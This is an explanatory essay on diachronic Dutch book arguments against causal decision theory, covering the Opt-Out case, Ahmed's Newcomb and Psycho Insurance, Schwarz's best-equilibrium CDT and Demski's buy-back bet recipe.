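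If the buyer pays, Tuesday's choice never takes place, so the seller has to forecast what he would do if he reached it. This raises the question of how anyone could know how accurate such forecasts are. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that in another two-stage problem, a predictor who relies on past choices needs data from people who knew about both stages. Causal decision theorists who pay the fee provide no such data. But the seller could collect some by setting the fee at 30 cents for a while, since causal decision theorists would then refuse to pay it and would buy boxes.

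### Tuesday's theory does the damage

An evidential decision theorist would also pay the fee on Monday if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday, because he, like the causal decision theorist, would expect to lose 25 cents if he refused. Someone who followed CDT on Monday and EDT on Tuesday would refuse to pay, because he would expect not to buy a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the Dutch book comes from the prospect of a purchase on Tuesday, not from using CDT on Monday.

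Spencer takes the same view of the agent who accepts a sure $35 to avoid the Frustrater. He compares her to someone with a brain lesion that makes them choose one of the worst options whenever they face a certain kind of decision. Such a person is right to avoid those decisions, but would not need to if they chose well.

Schwarz agrees that paying is reasonable for someone who expects to buy a box, but he denies that CDT permits the purchase. An agent who expects to profit from indecision on Tuesday, or to walk away, has no reason to pay on Monday. The agent should pay only if no norm of rationality applies on Tuesday and they happen to expect to buy a box, and Schwarz is not sure how bad that would be. But he accepts that it would be "somewhat problematic" if CDT licensed choices that add up to a sure loss, so his defence depends on his account of Tuesday's choice, which most formulations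 of CDT do not share.

### Could the buyer have refused both offers?

A Dutch book is a criticism only if the agent could have avoided the loss. A causal theorist may object that on Monday the buyer could not. The buyer can refuse the fee, but he cannot make himself refuse the boxes the next day, so "refuse both" is not one of his options. Spencer, though a critic of CDT, also denies that an agent can choose a sequence of acts at different times.

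Schwarz defends a similar view in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He argues that an agent should treat his future acts like the acts of another person. When both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma defect, each would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, Schwarz thinks it is irrelevant that an agent would have done better with a different series of choices if he controls only one choice at a time.

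This is a good defence of what the buyer does on Monday. If he is going to buy a box, paying the fee is the cheaper option. But it does not show that the loss was unavoidable, because he can refuse the fee on Monday and then refuse the boxes on Tuesday. He would buy a box only because of the theory he follows, whereas if a gangster were going to force him to buy one, 20 cents would be a reasonable price for escaping and no decision theory would be to blame.

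The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma is also weak, because the two prisoners want different things, while the buyer has the same goal on both days, to end up with as much money as possible. Schwarz himself says of another case that a tragedy of the commons cannot arise among agents who care only about their total payoff.

Spencer checks whether a conflict between earlier and later selves could explain the choice of the sure $35. He treats the two choices as a game between the selves and works out what each combination is worth to each of them. We can do the same for the Opt-Out case. Suppose the buyer thinks that exactly one box contains money and that both boxes are equally likely to be the one. For both selves, refusing the fee and buying a box is worth $0.50, refusing both offers is worth $0, and paying the fee is worth −$0.20. The causal decision theorist pays the fee even though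 both selves rank that option last.

However, a buyer who pays the opt-out fee never buys a box, and paying the fee was sensible given what he knew about himself. Any criticism of him must therefore be about what he would have done on Tuesday, and the argument that this would have been irrational comes mainly from the original Adversarial Offer. The Opt-Out case strengthens that argument by making the loss certain. In it, a causal decision theorist also judges in advance, by his own standards, that Tuesday's purchase will be a bad deal.

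### Nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday

Causal theorists already accept a dynamic inconsistency in Newcomb's problem, where an agent would pay to commit himself to one-boxing before the predictor examines him but takes both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer do not count this as a strong objection to causal decision theory, because the agent can no longer influence the contents of the boxes after the examination.

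They add that an evidential decision theorist cannot fairly object, since her own theory is inconsistent in a similar way. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, she would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before she sees the contents, because the commitment is evidence that the million is there. She would take both boxes after seeing the contents, because her choice is then no longer evidence about what they contain.

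No such event separates the two choices in the Opt-Out case. The seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so the buyer cannot influence their contents on either day. He learns nothing relevant overnight, and his desires do not change. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that he changes his mind only because CDT treats present choices differently from past and future ones. They consider this inconsistency much worse, partly because it leads to a Dutch book. Paying to commit oneself before Newcomb's prediction will probably earn $1 million, whereas the opt-out fee only protects the buyer from his own next decision.

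A causal theorist can reply that the buyer controls Tuesday's purchase on Tuesday but did not control it on Monday. Schwarz gives this answer about a different pair of choices. He admits it seems strange that CDT's advice depends on whether one treats two choices as one problem or two. The same is true in the Opt-Out case, where a causal decision theorist who had to settle both questions at once would refuse the fee and buy a box. Schwarz's explanation is that an agent who can choose a whole plan has more control than one who must make one choice at a time.

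This explains why the buyer can't decide on Monday to walk away on Tuesday. It explains less convincingly why buying a box should turn from a bad deal into a good one. The buyer gains control over the purchase but not over what the boxes contain, and the purchase was a bad deal because of their likely contents. A committed causal theorist can say that this is what it means to choose by causal consequences. The missing event does not refute that position, but without it causal theorists lose the explanation that makes their inconsistency in Newcomb's problem easy to accept.

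### Following an earlier policy

The buyer would not pay the fee if he could commit himself on Monday, so one might blame his loss on his inability to commit. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) examines a principle suggested by the work of Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it only affects agents who cannot bind themselves. In one of Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's examples, Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many, ever smaller pieces. Each piece seems worth taking, but she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. She would be safe if she could bind herself to stop after some number of pieces.

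Meacham rejects the principle because it amounts to saying that the agents would have been fine in a different situation. He would excuse a theory if agents following rival theories could not avoid the bad result without binding themselves either. That excuse does not apply in the Opt-Out case, because an evidential decision theorist refuses both offers without binding herself.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider changing the theory instead. Under what they call policy-CDT, the buyer does on Tuesday what he would have committed himself to on Monday, even though he made no commitment. This resembles resolute choice. The table shows the causal value of each policy to a buyer who thinks that exactly one box contains money and has no idea which. It also shows what the policies would be worth if he committed himself on Saturday, before the forecast.

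| Policy | Commitment on Monday | Commitment on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Refuse the fee, buy B1 | +$0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Refuse the fee, buy B2 | +$0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Refuse both offers | $0 | $0 |

Refusing both offers is always 20 cents better than paying the fee, so policy-CDT avoids the Dutch book. But a commitment on Monday comes too late to influence the forecast, so buying a box looks better than refusing both offers. The buyer declines to pay the fee, buys a box on Tuesday and loses 25 cents on average. This plan is also unstable. Schwarz observes about a similar case that a plan can have the highest causal value only if the agent believes he will not choose it. Once the buyer settles on B2, he expects the seller to have foreseen this and left B2 empty.

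A commitment on Saturday would influence the forecast, and refusing both offers would then be the best policy. The repair therefore works fully only if the buyer follows the policy he would have committed to at an early enough time, and it is hard to say how early that should be. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a rule that starts just before the first decision in the scenario. They imagine an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is examined by a predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday he would have liked to commit to taking one box, so the rule requires him to take one. Without the peppermint, his first decision would come after the examination, and he would take both boxes. Yet the peppermint has no bearing on the boxes, and he may not have known about them on Thursday.

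The same rule would give equally odd results in the Adversarial Offer. If the buyer had to decide about a peppermint before the seller made her forecast, he would keep his dollar on Tuesday. Without that earlier decision, he would buy a box. Policy-CDT thus violates separability, the principle that the right choice in a situation does not depend on what other decisions the agent has faced or might have faced.

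Meacham avoids the peppermint problem with a rule he calls committal decision theory. The agent evaluates complete strategies by her initial beliefs, or by the beliefs she should have had before receiving any evidence. She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation and beliefs. She doesn't need willpower or an earlier plan or commitment. But a causal version of this rule would also recommend one-boxing in an ordinary Newcomb problem, where the predictor makes the forecast during the agent's life. Most causal theorists would see that as giving up their theory. The rule also wouldn't stop every sale. Meacham notes that if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, even a causal decision theorist who could bind himself would take both boxes. A seller with an equally old forecast could still sell him a box.

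The best policy is also a poor guide for people who will not follow it. Under Meacham's rule, an alcoholic should go to a bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects that she would drink. Similarly, under policy-CDT, the buyer should refuse the opt-out fee even if he knows that he will give in and buy a box on Tuesday.

It is also unclear whose choices a policy should cover. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision, and that the couple share a bank account, the same beliefs and the same decision theory. If both follow standard CDT, she pays 20 cents to keep her husband away from the boxes. Policy-CDT does not obviously help, because each of them now has only one decision to make. If each follows a separate policy, the husband would still buy a box if he could, and his wife, foreseeing this, still pays the fee. They would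 avoid the loss by choosing a single policy for the household, but a theory of individual choice does not explain why two people should do that.

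## Ahmed's insurance cases: betting on whether one was predicted

The opt-out fee adds a decision before the choice that the seller has forecast. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, had earlier added one after the choice, in two cases from his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). In each case, an agent makes a choice that a predictor has forecast, then bets on whether the forecast was correct. A causal decision theorist ignores the evidence his first choice gives about the forecast when he makes that choice, but uses it when he bets.

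### Newcomb Insurance

The first stage is Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. The agent is almost certain that the predictor has foreseen his choice. After he chooses, but before anyone opens the opaque box, he must bet on whether she was right. If he bets that she was right, he wins $25 if she was and loses $75 if she was not. If he bets that she was wrong, he wins $75 if she was and loses $25 if she was not.

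The table adds the contents of the box to the result of the bet:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated agent starts with the second stage. Betting "right" is the better bet if he thinks the forecast is more than 75 per cent likely to be correct, and he does, so he knows how he will bet. With the bet settled, only the first and third rows are left for the first stage. Let *q* be his probability that the predictor expected him to take one box:

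One box: *q* × $125 − (1 − *q*) × $75 = *q* × $200 − $75

Both boxes: $25

One-boxing is causally better if *q* is above 0.5, and two-boxing is better if it is below. An agent who thinks the predictor expected him to take both boxes therefore takes both, bets "right" and collects a sure $25. Taking one box and betting "wrong" would have paid him a sure $75. An agent who thinks the predictor expected him to take one box takes one and bets "right". Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would have paid him $50 more under either forecast. Whatever he believes, CDT seems to lead him to a pair of choices that another pair dominates.

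The agent with the sure $25 has missed a gain, but nobody has exploited him. As in Newcomb's problem, he would not pay more to play than he expects to win.

### Could he have done better?

Ahmed uses the case to attack the two-boxers' argument that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem know they could have had another $1,000. Weirich (2015), in a review that shares the title *Evidence, Decision and Causality* with Ahmed's book, states the principle behind this argument: an option is irrational if you know that it makes you worse off than some identifiable alternative would have. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices should also accept it for sequences of choices. But both of the pairs of choices that CDT allows in Newcomb Insurance are irrational under the sequential principle. He thinks that if causal theorists reject the sequential principle for that reason, they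 leave the single-choice principle "completely unmotivated".

An evidential decision theorist also chooses a dominated pair. She takes one box and bets "right", because she expects close to $125 from that pair and at most $75 from any other. Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would have paid $50 more whatever the forecast was. Ahmed doesn't think this should trouble her, because he holds that dominance reasoning applies only when an agent's choice is not evidence about the states in the table, and she already sets it aside in Newcomb's problem. The causal theorist used such reasoning to defend two-boxing, so only he has to explain why he ignores it here.

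In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz replies that the principle for single choices rests on the idea that an agent should make the most of his situation, and that this motivation does not extend to sequences. At the first stage the agent controls only which boxes he takes, and Schwarz again treats the later choice as if it were another person's.

Suppose the agent will take one box and bet "right", and expects $125. If he took both boxes instead, he would still bet "right" and would get $25. If he took one box but then bet "wrong" at the second stage, he would get $75. Either change alone would make him worse off. He would have to make both to collect $175, and there is no moment at which he can do that. Having taken one box, he may tell himself that he should have taken both, so that he could now bet "wrong". Schwarz calls this loose talk, because an agent who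 had taken both boxes would still have bet "right".

Weirich similarly replies that an agent directly controls his present options but only indirectly controls a sequence, so we should judge a sequence by judging each choice in it. Both replies let causal theorists consistently keep the original principle and reject Ahmed's extension of it, so the charge that the original is unmotivated fails. But the outcome remains just as odd. Schwarz admits that one would expect the best plan and the best individual choices to agree when an agent's desires stay the same and no surprising information arrives, and both conditions seem to hold here.

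### Psycho Insurance

In the second case, the agent could actually lose money. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, describes an agent who can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing costs him $1 if the predictor expected him to press, and earns him $1 if she did not. Leaving the button alone costs nothing. Before he learns the result, he may bet that the prediction was right. He wins $0.50 if it was and loses $1.50 if it was not.

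The name recalls Andy Egan's 2007 case in which an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but only a psychopath would press it. In both cases, pressing the button is evidence that pressing it was a bad idea.

| | Forecast: press | Forecast: leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Press, bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Leave alone, bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Leave alone, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

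The bet breaks even if the predictor is right 75 per cent of the time. The agent trusts her more than that, so he will bet. Let *p* be his probability, at the first stage, that she expected him to press:

Press: −$0.50

Leave alone: −*p* × $1.50 + (1 − *p*) × $0.50 = $0.50 − *p* × $2

If *p* is above 0.5, pressing the button has the higher causal value. At 0.7, for example, not pressing is worth −$0.90. The agent presses, bets and loses 50 cents whatever the forecast was, although he could have kept his money by doing nothing at either stage. Ahmed calls this a diachronic Dutch book against CDT.

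In Weirich's version, the causal theorist foresees the bet and does not press the button, which is what CDT recommends if *p* is below 0.5. The objection is then that pressing without betting would have been 50 cents better under either forecast. This is a weaker objection because only the agent who presses faces a sure loss. The agent who doesn't press will probably win 50 cents, and the evidential decision theorist makes the same two choices.

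Ahmed (2018) gives a general explanation of CDT's losses in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*. When CDT ranks an agent's options, it ignores what they are evidence for, except where they also cause it. After the choice, that evidence becomes relevant to the next decision, so one can construct sequences in which a causal decision theorist is guaranteed to lose. Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong. He blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, from which evidence available to any observer is irrelevant or invisible.

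Psycho Insurance fits this description. A friend watching the agent would think all along that if the agent presses, the predictor probably expected him to. The agent agrees once he has pressed, and stakes $1.50 on it, but under CDT he could not use this evidence when deciding whether to press. In the Opt-Out case the order is reversed, and the buyer uses the evidence on Monday but ignores it on Tuesday.

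### Choosing the best stable state

Schwarz denies that CDT requires the agent to press. He defends a kind of CDT that permits only ratifiable acts, and in Psycho Insurance both acts appear ratifiable. He assumes that the predictor can foresee what the agent will do, even if the agent never makes up his mind.

Suppose that the agent has decided to press. He thinks that the predictor foresaw this, and expects to lose 50 cents. But if he left the button alone, her forecast would be wrong and he would lose $1.50, so he has no reason to change his mind. Now suppose that he has decided to leave it alone. He expects to win 50 cents, while pressing would lose him 50, so this decision is stable too. Schwarz also counts a state of even indecision as stable. It is worth $0 on average, and committing himself to either act would be worth −$0.50. Newcomb Insurance has the same structure:

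| State at the first stage | Newcomb Insurance | Psycho Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on one box, or on leaving the button alone | $125 | $0.50 |
| Decided on both boxes, or on pressing | $25 | −$0.50 |
| Evenly undecided | $75 | $0 |

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz distinguishes two ways of dealing with such cases. Permissive CDT allows any ratifiable option. Best-equilibrium CDT, which he prefers, allows only the best of these, ranked by how well the agent can expect to do given that the agent chooses each one.

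An agent who follows best-equilibrium CDT leaves the button alone, bets, and probably wins 50 cents, even if he starts out 70 per cent confident that the predictor expected him to press. Once he sees that leaving the button alone is the right choice, he becomes confident that he will do so, and therefore that she foresaw it. Ahmed's argument requires *p* to stay above 0.5, but for this agent it falls to nearly zero. In Newcomb Insurance he takes one box and expects $125, so he does not settle for the sure $25. The agent's pair of choices is still dominated, which Schwarz accepts.

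This defence borrows from EDT, since it ranks the stable options by their evidential value. The view is still causal, because two-boxing is the only stable option in Newcomb's problem, which leaves nothing to rank. Schwarz treats the threat of a sure loss as a reason to prefer this view to permissive CDT, so he does give exploitability some weight.

Best-equilibrium CDT also has the unusual consequence that an agent can be worse off for having the power to bind himself in advance. Schwarz lets the agent toss a fair coin, whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee, to decide how many boxes to take in the first stage of Newcomb Insurance. If the agent could settle both stages at once, his only stable plan would be to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75 on average. If he makes the two choices separately, he takes one box, bets "right" and expects $125. The power to bind himself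 costs him $50 on average because an agent who controls both stages cannot stably decide to take one box, so he cannot count on finding $100 in it.

Someone who follows best-equilibrium CDT may also abandon a plan halfway. In another of Schwarz's examples, an agent chooses whether to press each of two buttons in turn, and his payoff depends on what a predictor expected him to do. If she expected him to press only the first, he gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If she expected anything else, he gets $10 for pressing both and otherwise nothing. He is certain that her forecast is right. The only stable plan is to press both, for $10. But after pressing the first, he can also stably decide to stop there, for $12. Because this is the better of his two stable options, best-equilibrium CDT no longer allows him to finish the plan. This is dynamic inconsistency, but he does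 not lose money by it.

### Would he still trust the predictor?

Schwarz also suggests a way for permissive CDT to avoid the sure loss. Pressing counts as stable only because the agent thinks that if he left the button alone, he would still bet and lose $1.50. But he would bet only if he still believed the forecast was right, and it is not obvious that he would believe this.

Schwarz draws a comparison with a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem who is sure that the opaque box is empty. Schwarz thinks one can reasonably say that if this two-boxer took only the opaque box, he would not expect to find a million dollars in it. He would think that he was taking an empty box and that the predictor had made a mistake.

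Similarly, an agent who is sure that he will press the button, and that the predictor expected him to, may think that if he didn't press it, he would know her prediction was wrong. He would then decline the bet and lose nothing. This is better than losing 50 cents, so pressing would not be stable, and permissive CDT would not allow it.

The problem with this reply is that the same reasoning applies to an agent who has decided to leave the button alone. He is sure that the predictor foresaw this. If he pressed, he would know that her forecast was wrong, so he would decline the bet and keep $1, which is more than the 50 cents he now expects. Leaving the button alone is therefore unstable too, and best-equilibrium CDT can no longer recommend it. In Newcomb Insurance, an agent who had decided to take one box would likewise think that if he took both, he would bet "wrong" and collect $175. In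 his remark about loose talk, Schwarz assumed that the agent would still bet "right".

So a causal theorist cannot use both defences. If the agent would still trust the predictor after changing his mind, pressing is stable and permissive CDT allows the sure loss. If he would not, neither act is stable and he is left undecided. Schwarz does not settle the question, but he connects it with a known difficulty with reasoning backwards, where an agent must work out what he would rationally do after a step he would not rationally take.

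### Which causal theorists still lose

If the agent does keep trusting the predictor, the result depends on the version of CDT. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) sorts recent causal theories by what they recommend when each of two options is best if an accurate predictor expected it. The first stage of Psycho Insurance has this structure.

Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson agree with EDT in these problems, so their followers avoid the sure loss by not pressing the button. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco hold that either option is permissible, so their followers may press it and take the sure loss.

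Ralph Wedgwood, J. Dmitri Gallow, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett compare options by the sum of what each would pay under the two forecasts. With the bet included, pressing pays −$0.50 under either forecast, for a total of −$1. Not pressing pays −$1.50 or $0.50, which also totals −$1. Because the options tie, a bookie who offered a one-cent bonus for pressing could get agents who choose this way to press, bet and lose a sure 49 cents. The options in Newcomb Insurance also tie, at $50 each. Putting one cent in the transparent box would lead the same agents to take both boxes and accept $25.01 instead of a sure $75.

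In James Joyce's theory, the result depends on how likely the agent initially thinks he is to choose each option. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, agrees that an agent should evaluate acts by their causal value given his current beliefs. But he should not act on that evaluation until he has taken into account everything relevant to what his acts would cause, including evidence about what he is likely to do. Joyce has the agent deliberate in stages until nothing changes, as Solomon does for the Frustrater, using a model from Brian Skyrms. The agent may perform any act that still has a positive probability at the end.

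Joyce was answering objections like Egan's, which are based on cases where neither act is ratifiable. In those cases, deliberation ends with the agent torn between acts he values equally. In Psycho Insurance, it can end in a firm decision to press the button or a firm decision to leave it alone. Suppose the agent trusts the predictor completely, so his probability that she expected him to press always equals his probability of pressing. If that probability starts at 0.7, pressing is worth −$0.50 and leaving the button alone is worth −$0.90, so he becomes more inclined to press. By the time it reaches 0.9, leaving the button alone is worth −$1.30. He ends up certain that he will press, and takes the sure loss after considering all the evidence Joyce asks him to consider. If the probability starts at 0.3, leaving the button alone is worth −$0.10, and he ends up certain that he will leave it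 alone.

To make money from Psycho Insurance, a bookie would therefore have to choose his customers carefully, because anyone who leaves the button alone and bets will usually win 50 cents from him. The seller in the Adversarial Offer doesn't have to be selective if the buyers are orthodox causal decision theorists, since they all buy a box.

Best-equilibrium CDT is safe from Psycho Insurance, but Gallow put a harder case to Schwarz in the comments on his post. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, for free. He can then keep it or pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the order A, B, C, with A following C. A predictor has forecast which box he will end up with, and he is certain that she is right. She has left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and put an invoice for $100 in the third.

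Suppose he picks A. If the predictor expected him to keep it, A is empty and B contains $100, so exchanging gains him $40 and keeping gains him nothing. If she expected him to exchange it, B is empty and A contains the bill, so exchanging costs $60 and keeping costs $100. Exchanging is $40 better either way. Weatherson regards such dominance reasoning as part of the definition of CDT, so every version he surveys tells the agent to pay. He then has an empty box B and is $60 poorer, though he could have picked B at the start and kept it for nothing. The same thing happens if he starts with B or C, so foreseeing the exchange doesn't help him. An evidential decision theorist keeps whichever box she picks and loses nothing. The predictor need not be perfect, because exchanging A for B remains causally better as long as the agent thinks there is less than about a 13 per cent chance that the predictor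 expected him to end up with C.

Schwarz replied that no first choice is stable in this case, so the agent has to remain undecided at the first stage. If the predictor cannot foresee how his indecision will end, all three forecasts stay equally likely and he should keep his box. If she can foresee it, Schwarz agreed that the agent has to pay, and called the case worrying. Schwarz also found it odd that an agent who picked his box at random and did not yet know which one he had would prefer to keep it, yet would pay $60 to exchange it as soon as he found out, whichever box it was.

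## Demski's buy-back bet: a general recipe against causal expectations

In all the schemes so far, someone has designed a game around a prediction. In 2020, Abram Demski, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a recipe that leaves an existing decision as it is and adds two side bets. He claims that it works whenever an agent gives an act a positive probability and has different causal and evidential expectations for it.

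The bookie needs to know the act's causal value, its evidential value and the probability that the agent will perform it. The agent knows these numbers too, so the bookie has no private information and does not have to forecast the choice.

### The two bets

The act *a* has causal value *cdt* and evidential value *edt*. Just before the agent chooses, the bookie sells him a contract for 2*d*, which is void unless he performs *a*. If he does, the contract pays *cdt* − *U* when *cdt* is the higher of the two values and *U* − *cdt* when *edt* is, where *U* is the amount the act actually yields. In both cases, the agent is betting on the evidential estimate and against the causal one. If the payment is negative, he pays the bookie.

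Before he chooses, the agent treats his act as an event to predict, so he values the contract with ordinary conditional probabilities:

P(*a*) × |*cdt* − *edt*|

The agent buys the contract if 2*d* is less than this. Then, as part of the choice itself, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for *d*, so the agent can perform each act with or without selling.

Suppose he is considering *a*. By causal standards he expects it to yield *cdt*, so he expects the contract to pay nothing on average, and selling it gains him *d*. If he is considering any other act, the contract would be void, so selling it also gains him *d*. He therefore sells the contract whichever act he chooses. He paid 2*d*, got *d* back and no longer has the contract.

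### Applying the recipe to the two boxes

In the Adversarial Offer of Oesterheld and Conitzer, take a buyer who is sure he will buy a box and thinks he is equally likely to choose either. For him, buying B1 has a causal value of $0.50 and an evidential value of −$0.25. A contract on B1 pays $0.50 minus whatever he gains from the box. If B1 is empty, he loses $1 on it and the contract pays him $1.50. If B1 contains money, he gains $2 and owes the bookie $1.50. Beforehand, the contract is worth:

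0.5 × ($0.50 + $0.25) = $0.375

With *d* at $0.10, he pays $0.20 for it. The table shows his options when he chooses a box, excluding the $0.20 he has already spent. The last column uses the seller's 75 per cent accuracy.

| | Chosen box empty | Chosen box full | Causal value | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1, keep the contract | +$0.50 | +$0.50 | $0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Buy B1, sell the contract | −$0.90 | +$2.10 | $0.60 | −$0.15 |
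| Buy B2, keep the contract | −$1.00 | +$2.00 | $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Buy B2, sell the contract | −$0.90 | +$2.10 | $0.60 | −$0.15 |

B1 and the contract together pay 50 cents whatever the box contains, so the buyer could leave with a sure profit of 30 cents after paying for the contract. But a buyer who follows CDT also values B1 alone at 50 cents, so he takes the bookie's 10 cents and gives up the contract.

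He ends up 10 cents poorer than if he had ignored the bookie and bought the same box. He is sure to lose money on the side bets, but not overall, because he may still find $3 in the box. In the Opt-Out case, he is sure to lose money overall.

### A buyer who looks ahead

The recipe does not work on a sophisticated buyer, who foresees that he will sell the contract for 10 cents and so will not pay 20 cents for it. Demski criticizes the agent by saying that anyone who will predictably sell a bet back should not have bought it, but an agent who looks ahead can follow that advice.

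The bookie can fix this by making the second offer to everyone. Anyone who takes the bookie's side of the contract while choosing a box gets 10 cents, whether or not he bought the contract earlier. A causal decision theorist will accept, because the contract seems worthless to him at that point. If he has not bought it, he will receive 10 cents for an obligation he now values at −37.5 cents, an expected loss of 27.5 cents. If he buys the contract first, the two positions cancel and he loses only 10 cents. He therefore buys it to protect himself from his own next decision, as with the opt-out fee, although he could have refused both deals.

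Demski had used an offer of this kind in a cruder version of the argument, *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019). There the agent faces Death in Damascus and thinks he has an even chance of surviving in either city. As part of his choice, he can pay 1 unit for a bet that pays 3 units if he survives. Its causal value is 0.5 × 3 − 1, or half a unit, so he accepts. Right after he chooses a city, the bookie offers him half a unit in exchange for agreeing to pay 3 units if he survives. He is now sure that Death is waiting for him, so he accepts this too. The two payments of 3 units cancel, and he has lost half a unit.

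Foreseeing the second deal does not help this agent, because he would accept it even if he had refused the first. But the second deal comes after he has acted, so a causal theorist can say that the agent has learned which city he chose. In the 2020 version, both deals come before he acts, so the causal theorist can't give that reply. The argument is strongest when the bookie uses the 2020 order and also offers the second deal to everyone.

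### How likely the act has to be

The recipe depends on the agent giving the act a positive probability, and the difference between causal and evidential expectations helps show why. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines both for a population. The evidential expectation is the average result among people who actually perform the act. The causal expectation is the average result if everyone performed it, including those who in fact do something else.

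We can treat the buyer's uncertainty about himself in the same way. In the cases where he buys B1, it yields −$0.25 on average. In the cases where he buys B2, the seller has probably foreseen this and filled B1, so buying B1 instead would have yielded $1.25 on average. The causal value of B1 combines the two:

0.5 × (−$0.25) + 0.5 × $1.25 = $0.50

The disagreement with EDT comes entirely from the cases where he buys the other box. If he were certain to buy B1, there would be no such cases and both values would be −$0.25. This reflects what Sjölander calls consistency, the rule that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. If he were certain not to buy B1, he would expect the contract to be void. In either case he would pay nothing for the contract.

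The same calculation applies to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. A two-boxer who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he will take one box would pay up to $7,920 for a contract on one-boxing. He would pay up to 80 cents if he puts the chance at one in a million, and nothing if he is certain that he will take both boxes.

In a traditional Dutch book argument, any sure loss, however small, is a failure of rationality. Demski also considers a more lenient standard from logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or disproved. Such a reasoner cannot avoid every loss, but it should avoid losing without limit. By this standard, an agent's causal and evidential expectations could differ widely for acts it is very unlikely to perform.

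For acts with zero probability, Demski has a weaker argument. The bookie pays the agent a little to accept a contract on the act, with terms that look bad by causal standards, and later charges a little more to cancel it. An agent who does something else never needs to cancel, so the bookie has no guaranteed profit and this is not a Dutch book. Demski still finds it troubling that CDT would rank performing the act and paying to cancel above performing the act alone.

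### Agents that know what they will do

A causal theorist can object that a rational agent should not be uncertain about its own choice. The agent knows how it values each act, so it can work out which is best and give that act a probability of 1. Its causal and evidential expectations for that act are then equal, and a bookie cannot make money from a difference between its expectations for the other acts.

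Demski accepts that his argument does not apply to such an agent, but he thinks real agents are rarely certain of their choices. An agent may be unable to know the result of a deterministic procedure without running it. Some problems also reward unpredictability, such as one in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (abramdemski, 2018) that pays $100 minus the degree to which the agent expected its own act.

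An agent could also deliberately avoid certainty. Under what Demski calls the chicken rule, an agent refuses to perform any act it can prove it will perform, so if its logic is sound, it can never prove what it will do.

His other reply is that a theory of choice has to advise people who do not already follow it. Philosophers often judge a theory by its advice in situations its followers would never reach, and causal theorists do this themselves when they criticise EDT. If CDT recommends both side bets to someone who is uncertain what he will choose, the fact that a perfect follower of CDT would have been certain does not excuse the recommendation.

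The objection helps more in some problems than in others. In Newcomb's problem, a committed two-boxer has good reason to be sure that he will take both boxes, so the $7,920 contract is hard to sell to him. In the case of the two boxes, a causal theorist has no stable choice to be sure of. Demski similarly argues that in Death in Damascus, a causal theorist who insists on certainty has to give up the usual account of what CDT recommends.

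### Agents that act at random

Demski used to justify positive probabilities by imagining an agent that explores, occasionally performing each available act at random to learn what it does. Alex Mennen argued in reply that the recipe fails for exactly these agents.

Suppose an agent must perform every act with some tiny probability and only chooses which act gets the remaining probability. It will pay a small amount for a contract on an act it does not intend to perform. When it chooses its favourite act, it may sell the contract, which would be void if the favourite act goes ahead. This sale does not complete a Dutch book, because the contract's value comes from the rare occasions when the agent does something else by chance.

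Mennen adds that an agent who could decide on those rare occasions whether to keep the contract would keep it. The causal value of the act is the value of choosing it deliberately, so it is the wrong value to use when the agent chose something else and the act happened anyway.

Another commenter illustrated the problem with a man who will never choose to press a certain harmless button but may press it during a seizure. He buys insurance against the harm that comes with pressing it. If the chance is one in 1,000 and the harm would cost him $100, the insurance is worth 10 cents. Deciding not to press the button does not prevent a seizure, so he would be foolish to sell the insurance for 2 cents. The commenter suggested that CDT could give the right advice if it treated the decision as the act and the seizure as part of the environment.

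Demski answered that CDT also has to advise agents who explore, and that it advises them to accept a Dutch book even if they don't end up in one. This reply assumes the version of CDT that the commenter wanted to correct. A causal theorist who distinguishes decisions from slips need not give that advice. Mennen's objection therefore limits the recipe to acts that the agent might really choose. The options of the buyer of the boxes meet this condition, because he may decide on either box.

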